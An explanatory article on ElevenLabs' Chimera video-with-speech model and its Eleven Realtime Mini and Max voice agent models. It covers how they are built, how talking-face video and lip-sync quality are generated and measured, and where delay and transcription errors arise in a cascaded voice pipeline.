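# ElevenLabs' Chimera video model and Eleven Realtime v1 voice models

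## What ElevenLabs released in October 2026

ElevenLabs makes artificial voices. Its software reads text aloud, transcribes speech, copies voices from recordings, dubs videos into other languages and answers phone calls for other businesses. In October 2026 the company released three new AI models. Chimera generates video together with speech and is part of ElevenCreative, the company's platform for making and editing audio, images and video. Eleven Realtime v1 Mini and Eleven Realtime v1 Max, announced on 20 October, hold live spoken conversations. They are offered mainly through ElevenAgents, the company's platform for building and running voice and chat agents.

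### The company

According to *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022. They began with text-to-speech software, which turns written words into spoken audio. The company announced its first text-to-speech model, Eleven v1, alongside a funding round that valued the company at $9 million. By 30 September 2026, after a $300 million sale of employees' shares to investors, it was valued at $22 billion, double its February valuation (ElevenLabs, 2026).

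ElevenLabs' $22 billion valuation may soon be out of date. Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report of 25 November, writes that the company is in early talks to raise money at $33 billion and plans to start the round in the first quarter of 2027. The talks may not lead to a deal, so $22 billion is the safer number to quote. Annual recurring revenue (roughly, what current subscriptions and contracts bring in over a year) has reached $700 million, according to one unnamed person. ElevenLabs declined to comment on that figure, and its own last figure, from September, was $600 million. A $33 billion valuation would be about 47 times the $700 million, which is high even for this industry. Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, was valued at about 29 times its yearly revenue in January.

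ElevenLabs says enterprise customers account for 55% of its revenue. It credits much of its growth to ElevenAgents, whose agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February. It names Stripe, Deutsche Telekom and the governments of Ukraine and Greece among the customers. These are the company's own figures, from a statement about its valuation, but they help explain why a firm that started with software for reading text aloud would put so much work into software that can hold a phone conversation.

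### What happens when software answers the phone

Suppose a woman rings a shop because her parcel has not arrived, and a program picks up. Five terms cover most of what follows.

- *Speech to text* turns live or recorded speech into written words. The caller's voice becomes the line "Where is my parcel?"
- A *language model* is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. From the caller's line and the shop's instructions it produces "Could you give me the order number?"
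- A *tool call* is a request by a language model to outside software. Once the caller has read out her number, the model requests the status of order 4417 from the shop's order system.
- *Text to speech* does the last step: "It left the warehouse this morning" becomes a voice on the line.
- A *voice agent* is software that holds a spoken conversation and may carry out tasks during it. Here it is everything that answered the shop's phone.

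ElevenLabs says its customers use agents for jobs including refunds and exchanges, insurance renewals, phone plan upgrades and healthcare appointments. It also reports that voice agents resolve issues 31% faster than chat agents on average, but people who call may have different problems from people who type, which could explain the difference.

A business that wants such an agent has usually had to assemble it. *Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) describes how the developer chooses the speech recognition, the language model, the voice, and the parts that detect when somebody is speaking and decide when to answer. The developer then has to test and tune the system, because components that work well alone can work badly together. With Eleven Realtime, the customer chooses only between Mini and Max, and ElevenLabs makes the other choices.

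ElevenLabs markets the result as "Speech to Speech", which describes its input and output. According to Kim, Realtime has a cascaded architecture, in which speech to text passes text to a language model, which passes text to text to speech. But Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis*, a French report from launch day, presented Mini and Max as natively trained voice agents that do away with the old chain of separate models.

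### Two platforms and a quick year

ElevenLabs groups its products by the result the customer wants. Its home page, *Free AI Voice Generator & Voice Agents Platform*, lists ElevenCreative for content creation and ElevenAgents for customer experience. A separate product, ElevenAPI, lets programmers use the models in their own software.

*ElevenCreative*, ElevenLabs' product page, describes the platform as a place for creators, marketing teams and media companies to generate video, images, voiceovers, music and sound effects, edit them together, and adapt the result for other languages. *Building the interaction layer for AI* (Murphy, 2026) describes ElevenAgents as a platform for configuring, deploying and improving agents in sales, support, recruitment and operations. Unlike the files that ElevenCreative customers typically produce, these agents have to keep working after they are deployed.

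ElevenLabs added video to its creative products through other companies' models. In November 2025, according to AlternativeTo's *ElevenLabs debuts unified beta for image and video generation with audio tools* (2025), it launched a beta of Image & Video, which combined ElevenLabs' audio with visuals from models including Google's Veo, OpenAI's Sora, Kling, Wan and Seedance. Mulliner's *Introducing ElevenLabs Image & Video* describes the intended workflow, in which users generate a still image as a storyboard, turn it into clips with one of the video models, add an ElevenLabs voice and sync the speaker's lips to it, then move everything to an editor for music, effects and timing.

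By November 2026 the platform also had an Avatars tool for making lifelike on-screen figures, and outside suppliers were still joining. ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* describes one supplier's model, which turns a single photograph and an audio clip into a video of that person talking or singing, with blinks and gestures. It can make up to 59 seconds of video at a time, or 14 seconds at the highest resolution. Chimera therefore joined a catalogue that already offered several ways to make a talking figure, most of them using another company's video model.

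On 28 September 2026, ElevenLabs launched Eleven v4 and a faster variant, Eleven v4 Turbo. Both text to speech models cover more than 90 languages and are available in ElevenCreative and ElevenAgents. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) stress the acting in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. A user can write a direction such as "laughs" or "said angrily in French accent" in square brackets inside the script, and the model follows it. This is the main attraction for narration and advertising. Delay matters more for a phone agent, and they report that Turbo typically produces its first speech after about 150 milliseconds. A voice agent has to complete several other steps before it can speak, so a faster voice model leaves more time for them.

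Realtime followed three weeks later. Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's notes, dates the start of a gradual rollout to 19 October. ElevenLabs announced the models publicly on 20 October. According to the notes of 2 November, voice agents in every workspace (a customer's shared account) could use both models. A customer who read the announcement the day it came out may therefore have had to wait up to two weeks to try them.

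The notes of 19 October also cover a service that translates speech while the speaker is still talking and another that writes a soundtrack for an uploaded video. On 9 November, ElevenLabs released Scribe v3, a new generation of speech-to-text models. Murphy reports that two days later, at its event in New York, the company previewed Interaction Engine, a system that manages the rhythm of a conversation and chooses a cheaper or stronger language model for each part.

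Given this pace, test results from October may not apply to later versions of the Realtime models. ElevenLabs chooses the components behind each model, so it could presumably swap in a newer one without changing the model's name on the menu.

### Who each model is for

Chimera suits people who already work in ElevenCreative, such as someone making an advertisement or short film who needs a speaking character and wants to get the video and voice from one place.

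Mini and Max are both meant for live conversations. Kim recommends Mini as a low-cost model for AI assistants, teachers and interactive characters, and expects it to be sufficient for most uses. Max is for customer support, workflows with several steps, and lead qualification, which means finding out whether a caller is likely to buy. In these jobs the agent has to follow a procedure and often needs tool calls to complete it. A support agent that skips the identity check before changing an address causes a much bigger problem than a language tutor that briefly loses track of the conversation.

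Mini is the default. In the launch notes, as copied by Releasebot, ElevenLabs describes Mini as the faster and cheaper of the two models and says Max "reasons before it answers". But Max starts replying slightly sooner in the figures from both Kim and Journal du Net. Kim gives averages of 0.57 seconds for Max and 0.62 for Mini, while Journal du Net reported 0.47 and 0.50 seconds on launch day. These differences are tiny, so price and the difficulty of the task are probably better reasons than speed to choose one model over the other.

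Customers can use the Realtime models in two ways. In ElevenAgents, they select a model from a list, and the agent keeps its existing instructions, voice, tools and knowledge base (documents it can draw on). Programmers can also connect their own software through the Realtime API, which ElevenLabs runs separately from ElevenAgents. The API suits teams that want to try a different model in an existing voice product. It doesn't include the phone and WhatsApp connections, the knowledge base or the other platform features, and Kim advises anyone who needs those to start in ElevenAgents.

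### A finished clip and a live reply

The three models ElevenLabs released in October 2026 all produce a synthetic voice, but they have little in common as products because they differ in timing.

Chimera makes a finished clip. The user of a tool of this kind supplies the material, waits, and watches the result before anyone else does. If the mouth looks wrong or the line falls flat, they change the instructions and generate it again. The steps for Aurora 2.0 in ElevenLabs' guide follow this pattern: users upload a photograph and a recording, write a prompt, generate the clip, review it, and try again with a different prompt or picture. A minute's wait is annoying, but the audience sees only the best take, so the quality of that take matters most.

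A realtime voice system gets only one attempt at each reply. After about a second of silence, a caller starts to wonder whether the line has dropped. In that time the system has to detect that she has finished (she may only be looking for her order number), interpret what she said, produce an answer and start to speak. It cannot predict how long she will talk or what she will ask, and if she interrupts, the rest of its prepared sentence is useless. A voice that would be perfect for an audiobook is unsuitable for a live call if it takes three seconds to start.

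The same limit affects how much thinking a system can do. A video model can take longer on a difficult scene without much harm, but a voice agent that takes longer on a difficult question leaves the user waiting in silence. ElevenLabs is therefore making a fairly bold claim when it sells Max as the model for complex tasks, with a reply that starts in about half a second.

Mistakes are also harder to catch in time with a voice agent than with a video clip, because the agent acts while it talks. If speech to text turns "fifteen" into "fifty" and the language model then makes a tool call to refund that amount, the money may be gone before anyone at the company has read a transcript. A bad clip wastes some credits and an afternoon, but a person normally decides whether to publish it.

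## Chimera and the generation of video with speech

Chimera combines ElevenLabs' own voice model, Eleven v4, with Seedance 2.5, a video model from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. ElevenLabs released Eleven v4 in September. The source for this pairing is РИАМО's *ElevenLabs выпустила нейросеть Chimera для генерации видео с «живыми» людьми*, a short Russian news report on ElevenLabs' presentation video.

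РИАМО reports that Chimera produces detailed video synchronized with realistic, emotional speech, including accurate lip movements. Users can set the tone of a line, such as irritated, tired or confiding, and match it to the character's face and actions. They can also control the video frame by frame and the sound sample by sample, where a sample is one of the tens of thousands of numbers that make up each second of digital sound. ElevenCreative users already have access.

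Almost nothing else about Chimera is public. It presumably came out after Eleven v4, which dates from 28 September 2026, but no available source gives its release date, price, maximum clip length, resolution, or the languages and voices it offers. It is also unclear whether a script is enough to make a video or whether users must also supply a photograph of the character or a recording. Releasebot's copy of ElevenLabs' release notes from mid-September to 17 November doesn't mention Chimera, although it includes changes as small as an expiry date for access keys. The notes are mainly for programmers, so Chimera may not yet be available for them to use in their own software.

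ElevenLabs trained the voice half of Chimera and ByteDance trained the video half, but how the two are connected is unknown. РИАМО describes Chimera both as a new multimodal neural network (one that handles several kinds of data) and as an integration of two existing products. A new network would have needed its own training, while an integration might only pass files between two finished models.

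Suno, which makes a popular AI song generator, was much more open about a similar product. Mediasat's *AI Music Service Suno Launches Music Video Generation* (2026) describes Visuals, a Suno tool that makes videos for existing songs, with characters who lip-sync to the vocals. Visuals uses a version of the Chinese company MiniMax's H3 model that Suno fine-tuned, or trained further on its own data. Clips run up to 15 seconds, and $15 buys about three minutes of video. ElevenLabs may have fine-tuned Seedance in the same way, or may just send requests to it.

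### What the two parts can do alone

Staniszewski and Dabkowski of ElevenLabs report that Eleven v4 ranked first with the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and that about 75% of listeners preferred it to competing models in blind comparisons. As an example of what the model should get right, they give the line "I need you to stay calm", which a doctor would say gently to a frightened patient and a squad leader in a game would shout. The comparisons were about speech, though, and a voice that is excellent on its own can still look wrong with a particular face.

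Seedance 2.5 already generates sound as well as video. In its launch post of 31 July, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), ByteDance Seed says the model builds on the "joint-generation architecture" of Seedance 2.0. It generates up to 30 seconds of both in one pass, and users can then extend the clip several times. They can supply up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips for it to draw on. Cloudflare, which offers the model to programmers, adds that users can supply audio alone and can also fix the first and last frames.

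Chinese reviewers tried Seedance 2.5 within days. *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, a hands-on test published by 钛媒体 on 2 August, found that clips, previously limited to 15 seconds, had become longer and steadier, but that the details still fell short. It also found that timed instructions were accurate to within one second. That is good enough for "he turns round at six seconds" but far too coarse for lip movements, since a second of film usually contains 24 frames. If Chimera really offers frame-by-frame control, it goes beyond Seedance's timed instructions, though the claim comes from a promotional video and may be an exaggeration.

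ByteDance has since trained a version that is better at faces. IT之家's *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 4K 模型，面向影视级画面生成* reports that Seedance 2.5 4K, released on 23 October, was specially trained on facial expressions and small movements. Only some business customers have access, and they can try a scene cheaply at low resolution before paying for the 4K version. No source connects this version with Chimera, so the 30-second limit and 4K resolution are known only for ByteDance's models, and Chimera's limits could be lower.

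### How a network turns noise into a clip

Most current video generators, and many sound generators, use diffusion. They start with random noise and remove it step by step until a clip remains. To train one, engineers take a real clip, *x*, which inside a computer is a long list of numbers, and mix it with random numbers, *ε*:

*x_t* = (1 − *t*)·*x* + *t*·*ε*

Here *t* is the share of noise, from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (only noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a description of the clip, and learns to predict *ε* − *x*, the difference between the noise and the clip. Suppose one number in the clip is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and *t* is 0.5. The mixture is 0.2 and the correct prediction is −1.2. Subtracting *t* times the prediction from the mixture gives 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8, the original number.

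When generating a new clip, the network has no original to recover. It starts from pure noise, which is compatible with any number of clips, so it works in small steps and makes a new prediction after each. This method is a recent form of diffusion called flow matching, and older forms mix in the noise differently. To reduce computation, the network usually works on a compressed version of the clip, and a separate decoder expands the result into pictures or sound.

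Attention is the operation that lets one part of a clip affect another. The network divides the clip into small pieces, such as the area around a mouth for a few frames, or a few hundredths of a second of sound. For each piece it computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the mouth's query, *q*, by the key, *k*, of each other piece, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

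weights = softmax(*q*·*k* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and softmax is the function that does the conversion. The network then adds up the values in those proportions. If the sound "m" has a weight of 0.7, and the sounds on either side have 0.2 and 0.1, the mouth's new numbers depend mostly on the "m", so the lips should close. The network learns this connection from many hours of film in which the sound and the closed lips occur together, without anyone writing a rule for it.

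There are three main ways to use these tools to make a talking character, and they differ in whether the sound or the picture comes first. A ten-second clip illustrates the differences. A man stands in a doorway, says "I'm not angry," and pauses. Then he turns towards the window and says "I'm just tired," with his face half hidden. At 24 frames a second, the clip has 240 frames. At 48,000 audio samples a second, a common rate for film sound, it has 480,000 samples, or 2,000 per frame.

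### Making the speech first

In a speech-first design, a text-to-speech model turns the script into a finished recording. A video model then takes the recording, usually with a photograph or description of the character, and generates pictures to fit it. The sound stays clean and fixed while the video model removes noise from the pictures, so the pictures can't affect the sound.

*Seeing Voices* (2025), a paper from the video software company Captions, describes a model of this kind called Mirage. It generates a video of a person talking from a recording, and it can invent the person. When users have only a script, a separate text-to-speech model can make the recording. Mirage uses ordinary attention over the pieces of sound and picture together, whereas earlier systems often had special parts for faces or speech. The researchers trained it on footage of people talking. They judged its results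 better than those of more specialised designs, though developers tend to favour their own models.

For the man in the doorway, the user first works only on the recording. With Eleven v4, they could add the direction "tired" before the second line and try again until the delivery is right. Suppose the finished recording has the first line from 0.5 to 2 seconds, silence until 6 seconds, and then the second line. The video model should close his lips on the "m" of "I'm" in both lines, because the recording determines when each "m" occurs.

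The pause is harder because four seconds of silence contain no information about when he turns. He may turn at 3 seconds, at 5, or slowly throughout. He may also stand unnaturally still, because a model that learned to move faces with speech has little to guide it during silence. A man who turns to a window sounds duller and further away, but the speech model made his voice without any picture, so in the second line he will probably still sound as if he is facing the microphone.

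Users can repair some of this by hand. In October, according to release notes collected by Releasebot, ElevenLabs added audio effects to its text to speech, including the speaker's apparent distance and room echo. A user could generate the second line separately and make the speaker sound farther away, but they would have to notice the problem and know which setting to change.

### Making the video first

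The opposite order starts with a video of the character, either silent or with a soundtrack the user plans to replace. The user adds a voice, and a lip-sync model then repaints the mouth in each frame to match it. This is the natural method for dubbing, where the video already exists and the actor won't be filmed again.

It suits the doorway clip less well, because the video model has to generate mouth movements before anyone has recorded the line. The model might make the man's mouth move for three seconds when the finished voice track for "I'm not angry" lasts only a second and a half. The user can then slow the voice down, which spoils the delivery, or have the lip-sync model close his mouth early, which leaves his eyebrows, throat and hands moving as if he were still speaking.

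Lip-sync models can also copy too much from the original video. *LatentSync* (Li et al., 2024) reports that such a model may learn to infer the mouth's shape from the movement of the rest of the face and partly ignore the audio. This shortcut works in training, where the face and the audio match, but it fails in the tool's intended use, which is adding new speech to existing video.

The man's turn toward the window adds another problem, because it hides most of his mouth from the camera and the lip-sync model has to repaint the small, slanted part that still shows. Blurred lips and a flickering jaw are typical faults at such moments. However, the user has full control of the staging and can redo the voice as often as they like without changing a turn that looks good.

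### Making both at once

In joint generation, one process produces the video and the sound, and each can influence the other. The network starts with noise for both. At every step, the pieces of picture and the pieces of sound attend to each other, and the network removes a little noise from both. Early on, both are little more than rough outlines, but a hint of a closed mouth at 0.6 seconds makes an "m" at that moment more likely, and vice versa.

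LTX-2, an open model from the software company Lightricks, is a well-documented example. *LTX-2* (HaCohen et al., 2026) describes two connected networks, one with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) for video and one with 5 billion for sound. The video network is larger because video contains more to generate. Attention layers connect the networks in both directions and use timing information to match each piece of sound to its frames. Google DeepMind's technical report on Veo 3 (2025), a video model that helped make generated dialogue familiar, also describes a diffusion process applied to picture and sound together.

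Of these methods, only joint generation lets the man's turn and the change in sound develop together in the doorway clip. His voice can become duller as his head moves, because voices usually do in film of people turning away. He can also take a breath during the pause, and his shoulders can rise with it.

Joint generation gives the user less control, though. If the only mistake is that the man says "tried" instead of "tired", generating the clip again may also change his face, the light and the timing of the turn. Editing tools help with this, and ByteDance Seed promises edits to the sound and picture at chosen times. A joint model may also invent a good voice for one clip and a different one for the next, which doesn't work for a character who appears in twenty clips. HaCohen and colleagues report that LTX-2 sometimes gives a line to the wrong character in scenes with several people.

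A little notation shows where the methods really differ. Let *s* be the script and staging, *a* the audio and *v* the video. Each *p* is the probability of the thing before the bar, given what comes after it:

- speech first: *p*(*a* | *s*) × *p*(*v* | *a*, *s*)
- video first: *p*(*v* | *s*) × *p*(*a* | *v*, *s*)
- both at once: *p*(*a*, *v* | *s*)

These three expressions are equal by the ordinary rules of probability, so a perfect speech model followed by a perfect video model would make clips as good as those of a perfect joint model. But most real speech models were trained on audio without video, and most receive the words of the script but not the staging, so the voice doesn't reflect the doorway or the window when it should. Giving the speech model a description of the scene would close part of the gap without joint generation.

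### Where Chimera fits

No source supports placing Chimera in any of these groups. Seedance 2.5 is a joint model, but Chimera as a whole is joint only if Eleven v4's speech and Seedance's pictures influence each other while both are being generated. Chimera is a speech-first system with an unusually capable video model if Eleven v4 finishes the speech before Seedance starts, and video-first if Eleven v4's voice replaces a soundtrack that Seedance has already made.

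A speech-first Chimera would be fairly easy to build, since Seedance accepts audio clips, but Seedance uses them as loose references rather than exact soundtracks. ahoi.dev's *ElevenLabs Now Supports Seedance 2.0 For Advanced Video Generation* says that the previous version blends references for look, movement and sound into a new whole. The voice in the video might therefore resemble the Eleven v4 recording without reproducing it. ElevenLabs could replace the generated voice with the original recording, but then every small difference in timing would be visible in the lip movements.

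РИАМО describes Chimera as creating the video "synchronously" and also as laying voices over it, which is consistent with almost any way of combining video and speech.

Users could test whether information about the scene affects the sound by keeping the script, voice and emotional setting the same and moving the man from the doorway to the far end of a long corridor. If his voice changed to suit the corridor, that would count against the simplest speech-first arrangement, in which Eleven v4 gets only the words. It wouldn't prove joint generation, because the system could be passing a written description of the corridor to the voice model or adding echo afterwards.

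### How to measure a talking face

People notice mistimed sound more readily when it comes early than when it comes late. The International Telecommunication Union's recommendation BT.1359 (1998), a broadcasting standard, puts the threshold for noticing a mismatch at about 45 milliseconds for early sound and about 125 for late sound. This makes sense because sound travels more slowly than light, so people are used to hearing distant things late. One frame at 24 frames a second lasts about 42 milliseconds, so an error of two frames is noticeable if the voice is early but will probably go unnoticed if it is late.

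Researchers usually measure lip synchronisation with SyncNet, a network that Chung and Zisserman introduced in *Out of time* (2016). It turns five frames of a mouth and the matching fifth of a second of sound into two lists of numbers, which are close together when the mouth and the sound fit. The test then shifts the sound earlier and later, one frame at a time, and records the distance between the lists at each shift. The shift with the smallest distance is the estimated timing error. The smallest distance is also used as a score, where lower is better. The confidence score is the median distance minus the smallest one, and higher is better.

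Suppose the smallest distance for a clip is 6.5, with the sound two frames early, and the median distance is 13.5. The confidence is 13.5 − 6.5 = 7. At SyncNet's 25 frames a second, the timing error is 80 milliseconds, which many viewers would notice.

These scores can be misleading. Li and colleagues improved SyncNet's accuracy from 91% to 94% on a set of high-resolution videos of people talking, so even the better version was wrong about 6% of the time. Developers also use SyncNet to train lip-sync models, and a model trained this way can score better than its videos look. For the doorway clip, the score would measure very little beyond the first line, because the pause has no speech to match and the mouth is hardly visible during the second line. The clip could score well and still have a clumsy turn and a lifeless pause, which are the parts a director would care about.

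Voice similarity is measured in a similar way. A network trained to tell speakers apart turns each of two recordings into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the lists. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score near 0. Two real recordings of one person don't reach 1, because nobody speaks the same way twice. *Seed-TTS* (Anastassiou et al., 2024), ByteDance's paper on its own speech models, reports about 0.73 for real English speakers compared with themselves, so a generated voice that scores 0.7 may be very close to the real one. Scores from different networks are not comparable, and a change of mood can lower the score even when the speaker is the same. The effect of mood matters for a product whose selling point is that a character can sound irritated in one clip and confiding in the next.

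Chimera has no public score on any of these measures, and no independent test of it has appeared. A useful test would run the same scripts through Chimera, Seedance 2.5 alone, and Eleven v4 followed by a lip-sync model. Both viewers and SyncNet would score the results, and the scripts would include many characters who stop talking and turn around.

### What ElevenCreative could do already

According to РИАМО, ElevenLabs' presentation starts from the idea that video generation and speech synthesis advanced quickly over the past decade but stayed separate. That fairly describes ElevenLabs' own history, but not the field in autumn 2026, or even ElevenCreative, which already offered a route of each kind.

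Aurora 2.0 started with the speech, generating video from a single photograph and a recording. ElevenLabs offers its output at four resolutions, from 480p to 2K. The workflow that Mulliner set out in 2025 started with another company's video and added an ElevenLabs voice. ElevenLabs' *AIビデオジェネレーター*, the Japanese page for its video generator, lists VEED and OmniHuman as the tools that then match the lips to the speech.

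Joint generation came with Seedance 2.0, which ahoi.dev reports creates motion and sound simultaneously in ElevenCreative, so that dialogue, music and effects line up with the picture. The release notes of 23 September already directed users of an older Seedance model to Seedance 2.0, so it was available there before Chimera.

The platform's Avatars tool is harder to classify. It seems to give the user a face and a voice in one step, but the software may take several. It could generate the speech with one model, pass it to a second and return only the finished video. The same caution applies to Chimera, which is also one option in a menu.

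Chimera could spare users from choosing among methods that each have a drawback. Seedance 2.0 alone generated the voice and face together, but the voice was ByteDance's. A lip-sync tool let users add an ElevenLabs voice, but it altered the mouth to match. Aurora generated a face that moved with an ElevenLabs voice, but it had to start from a single photograph. A system that combined Eleven v4's acting with a full Seedance scene, including a moving camera and a character who can walk out of the room, would be better than any of these for short films and advertisements. It would also give people a reason to use Seedance through ElevenLabs when they have other options. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* reports that ByteDance had already added Seedance 2.0 to CapCut, its own very popular video editor.

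The arrangement also leaves Chimera dependent on a supplier. OpenAI closed the programming interface to its Sora video models on 24 September 2026. According to Releasebot's copy of the notes, Sora 2 then disappeared from ElevenCreative's menu, and customers who had built it into an automated workflow had to choose another model before the workflow would run again. ByteDance retired Seedance 1.5 Pro on 11 November. When ByteDance retires Seedance 2.5, ElevenLabs will have to rebuild half of Chimera around another model, and characters may look different in the new version.

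## How Eleven Realtime turns speech into a spoken reply

Eleven Realtime takes in speech and returns speech, but works with text in between. Kim says in the announcement that the old chain is still there, so Journal du Net was wrong to call Realtime a true speech-to-speech model that replaces that chain. ElevenLabs justifies the name "Speech to Speech" partly by noting that testers can rank Realtime on the same leaderboards as fused models (one network that processes and produces speech) and duplex models (which listen and speak at the same time).

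Eleven Realtime is also a cascade, but ElevenLabs configures it instead of the customer. ElevenLabs' documentation page *ElevenAgents* can suggest otherwise, because it offers customers a choice between Realtime models and a "fully cascaded, configurable pipeline". Other companies sell the same arrangement. Deepgram's *Architecture Overview*, for example, describes a service with one connection for audio in both directions and an ordinary cascade behind it. A customer who sees only the connection can't tell whether the service uses a cascade.

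### From "Where is my order?" to an answer

Suppose the woman with the missing parcel has already read out her order number, 4417, and now asks, "Where is my order?"

Her device turns the sound into numbers and sends them in small pieces while she is still talking. The Realtime API accepts uncompressed audio at 24,000 samples a second, so a 20-millisecond piece contains 480 samples. A detector checks each piece for speech so that the system doesn't try to transcribe background noise, such as her kettle.

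Speech to text also starts before she finishes. It produces a partial transcript ("Where", then "Where is my") and revises it as more sound arrives. Waiting longer to settle on a word reduces mistakes, because the next few sounds help to identify it, but it also adds delay. ElevenLabs released Scribe v2 Realtime, a live transcription model, in November 2025. *Introducing Scribe v2 Realtime* lists prediction of the next word and punctuation among the model's features, under the name "negative latency". After "Where is my", "order" is a good guess for somebody calling a shop. If she says "refund" instead, the system has to discard any work it based on the guess.

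Once the system decides that she has finished her turn, it finalizes the transcript. The language model receives the transcript along with the shop's instructions, the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools. It writes its output a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. That text doesn't include the location of her parcel, so the model's first useful output is a tool call containing the name of the shop's order lookup and the number 4417. The shop's software runs the lookup and returns a line such as "dispatched 08:12, delivery tomorrow by 12:00". The language model then runs again with this line added to its input and writes the answer.

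A slow lookup would leave the user listening to silence, so ElevenAgents can have the agent say something like "Let me check that for you" before a tool call. An automatic setting takes into account how long the tool usually needs. According to ElevenLabs' release notes, Realtime agents also run tool calls in parallel, so two half-second lookups can take half a second in total. This doesn't help if the second lookup needs the result of the first, as when a courier's website requires a tracking number that only the shop's system has.

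Text to speech can start as soon as it has the first phrase. For example, an answer might be "It left the warehouse this morning, and the courier expects to deliver it tomorrow before noon." A language model that writes 40 words a second needs 0.4 seconds for these 16 words, while a voice speaking 150 words a minute needs more than six seconds. Waiting for the full text would add a little delay here and a lot in a longer answer. However, starting early means choosing an intonation before the sentence is complete, so the voice might say "It left the warehouse this morning" cheerfully when the next words are "but the courier has lost it".

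The finished sound goes back to her device in pieces, and playback begins while text to speech is still generating the rest.

### Which models are in the chain

ElevenLabs has not named the components of Mini or Max. The best clue is its post on voice agent designs, *Cascaded vs Fused Models*. It classes Eleven Realtime as "advanced cascaded" and names Scribe v2 Realtime as the transcriber for that category. But ElevenLabs dates the post to 4 March 2026, seven months before Eleven Realtime came out, so it must have added the reference to Eleven Realtime later. It may not have checked whether the older sentence about Scribe still applied.

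Scribe v2 Realtime is still a plausible candidate. Earlier this year ElevenLabs made its realtime Scribe option the default transcriber for ordinary ElevenAgents agents. Its successor, Scribe v3 Live, came out three weeks after Eleven Realtime launched. On recordings in 73 languages, ElevenLabs measured a 44% lower "semantic" word error rate for the new model, which presumably focuses on mistakes that change the meaning. ElevenLabs' *Choosing the right model* now recommends Scribe v3 Live for live transcription and Eleven v4 Turbo for expressive conversational agents. Eleven Realtime could use either Scribe model, or a private version of one.

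The language model is harder to guess. According to ElevenLabs' *Models*, customers building an ordinary agent can choose from several dozen, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and several open models that ElevenLabs hosts itself. ElevenLabs doesn't tell customers which model Realtime uses. Mini and Max probably differ mostly in this component, since ElevenLabs markets Max for its reasoning and the two are about equally fast.

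### Where the half second goes

ElevenLabs has published speeds for two likely components. Scribe v2 Realtime takes about 150 milliseconds to transcribe speech, and v4 Turbo has a median inference latency, or computing time, of about 100 milliseconds, according to Staniszewski and Dabkowski. The table uses these figures in an example timeline for a short answer without a tool call, and the other four durations are invented. Times are in milliseconds, and the last two columns start when the caller stops speaking.

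| Step | Duration | Finished, one step at a time | Finished, with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her last sound reaches the server | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Scribe transcribes the last words | 150 | 200 | 200 |
| The system decides that her turn is over | 200 | 400 | 250 |
| The language model writes a first phrase | 250 | 650 | 450 |
| v4 Turbo produces the first sound | 100 | 750 | 550 |
| The sound reaches her | 50 | 800 | 600 |

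Overlapping the steps saves 200 milliseconds, a quarter of the total, without making any component faster. The system looks for the end of her turn while Scribe is still transcribing. The language model starts drafting a reply at 200 milliseconds, before the system has confirmed that she has finished, and the system discards the draft if she keeps talking. Adding up the components' published latencies therefore doesn't give the latency of the whole system.

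The 600 milliseconds in the table falls between the averages of 570 and 620 that Kim gives for Max and Mini. This isn't evidence that the budget is right, because slightly different invented figures would have produced 500 or 900.

The published speeds are also hard to interpret. ElevenLabs says in its documentation that the 150 milliseconds apply to partial transcripts and exclude delays from the network and the customer's software. When it added the same Scribe model to its agents platform, it gave a figure of 30 to 80 milliseconds. The two figures may measure different things, but the company doesn't explain the difference. For v4 Turbo, the 100 milliseconds cover only computing time, and the typical time to the first speech is 150 milliseconds.

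A tool call can add a lot of delay. If the lookup takes 400 milliseconds and the language model needs another 250 to start its answer, the caller waits 1.25 seconds before hearing anything. If the agent first says "Let me check that for you", she hears a voice after 600 milliseconds, and the answer can be ready before that phrase ends. She doesn't get the information any sooner, but she doesn't think the line has dropped.

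Max's speed is puzzling because it reasons before it answers, and extra reasoning can delay a reply. *Models* advises developers of live agents to start with little reasoning for that reason. If Max used Scribe v2 Realtime and v4 Turbo one after the other, only 320 of its 570 milliseconds would remain for the network, the end-of-turn decision and the reasoning.

In later release notes, ElevenLabs says it fixed a bug in which the "Realtime Max opener" spoke a tool call aloud as if it were part of the conversation. The company doesn't explain what the opener is, but the name suggests a quick first phrase that plays while a slower model prepares the rest of the reply. If so, the time to first audio for Max would measure how quickly it says something like "Sure, let me look", and the wait for the actual answer could be much longer.

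### What a transcript leaves out

If the agent tells a caller that her parcel will be three days late and she replies, "Great, thanks," she seems satisfied in the transcript, but anyone listening would know she isn't.

A transcript can also hide hesitation. "Four four, um, one seven? I think?" may become "4417", which looks certain. If her husband shouts "seventy!" from the kitchen while she is speaking, a single line of text can't easily show that two people spoke at once. The transcriber may drop his word or attribute it to her.

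Some notation makes the loss precise. Let *a* be the caller's audio, *w* a possible transcript and *r* a possible written reply. A system that used all the available information would consider every transcript and weight it by its probability:

*p*(*r* | *a*) = Σ_*w* *p*(*w* | *a*) × *p*(*r* | *w*, *a*)

A basic cascade picks the most likely transcript, *ŵ*, and replies using only *p*(*r* | *ŵ*). It discards the other transcripts and their probabilities, as well as the audio, which carried her tone. Suppose the transcriber gives "4417" a probability of 0.6 and "4470" a probability of 0.4. The language model receives only "4417", without the probabilities. If she said "4470", the lookup may return a stranger's parcel, and the voice will report its location without expressing any uncertainty.

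Errors can accumulate across the stages of a cascade. If three stages each work correctly 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three succeed in 0.95³ of cases, or about 86%. Real failures aren't independent, and a later stage can sometimes correct an earlier error. A language model used by a shop will almost certainly treat "Where is my odour?" as a question about an order. But context doesn't help it spot a wrong digit in the same way, which is a good reason to have the agent read numbers back.

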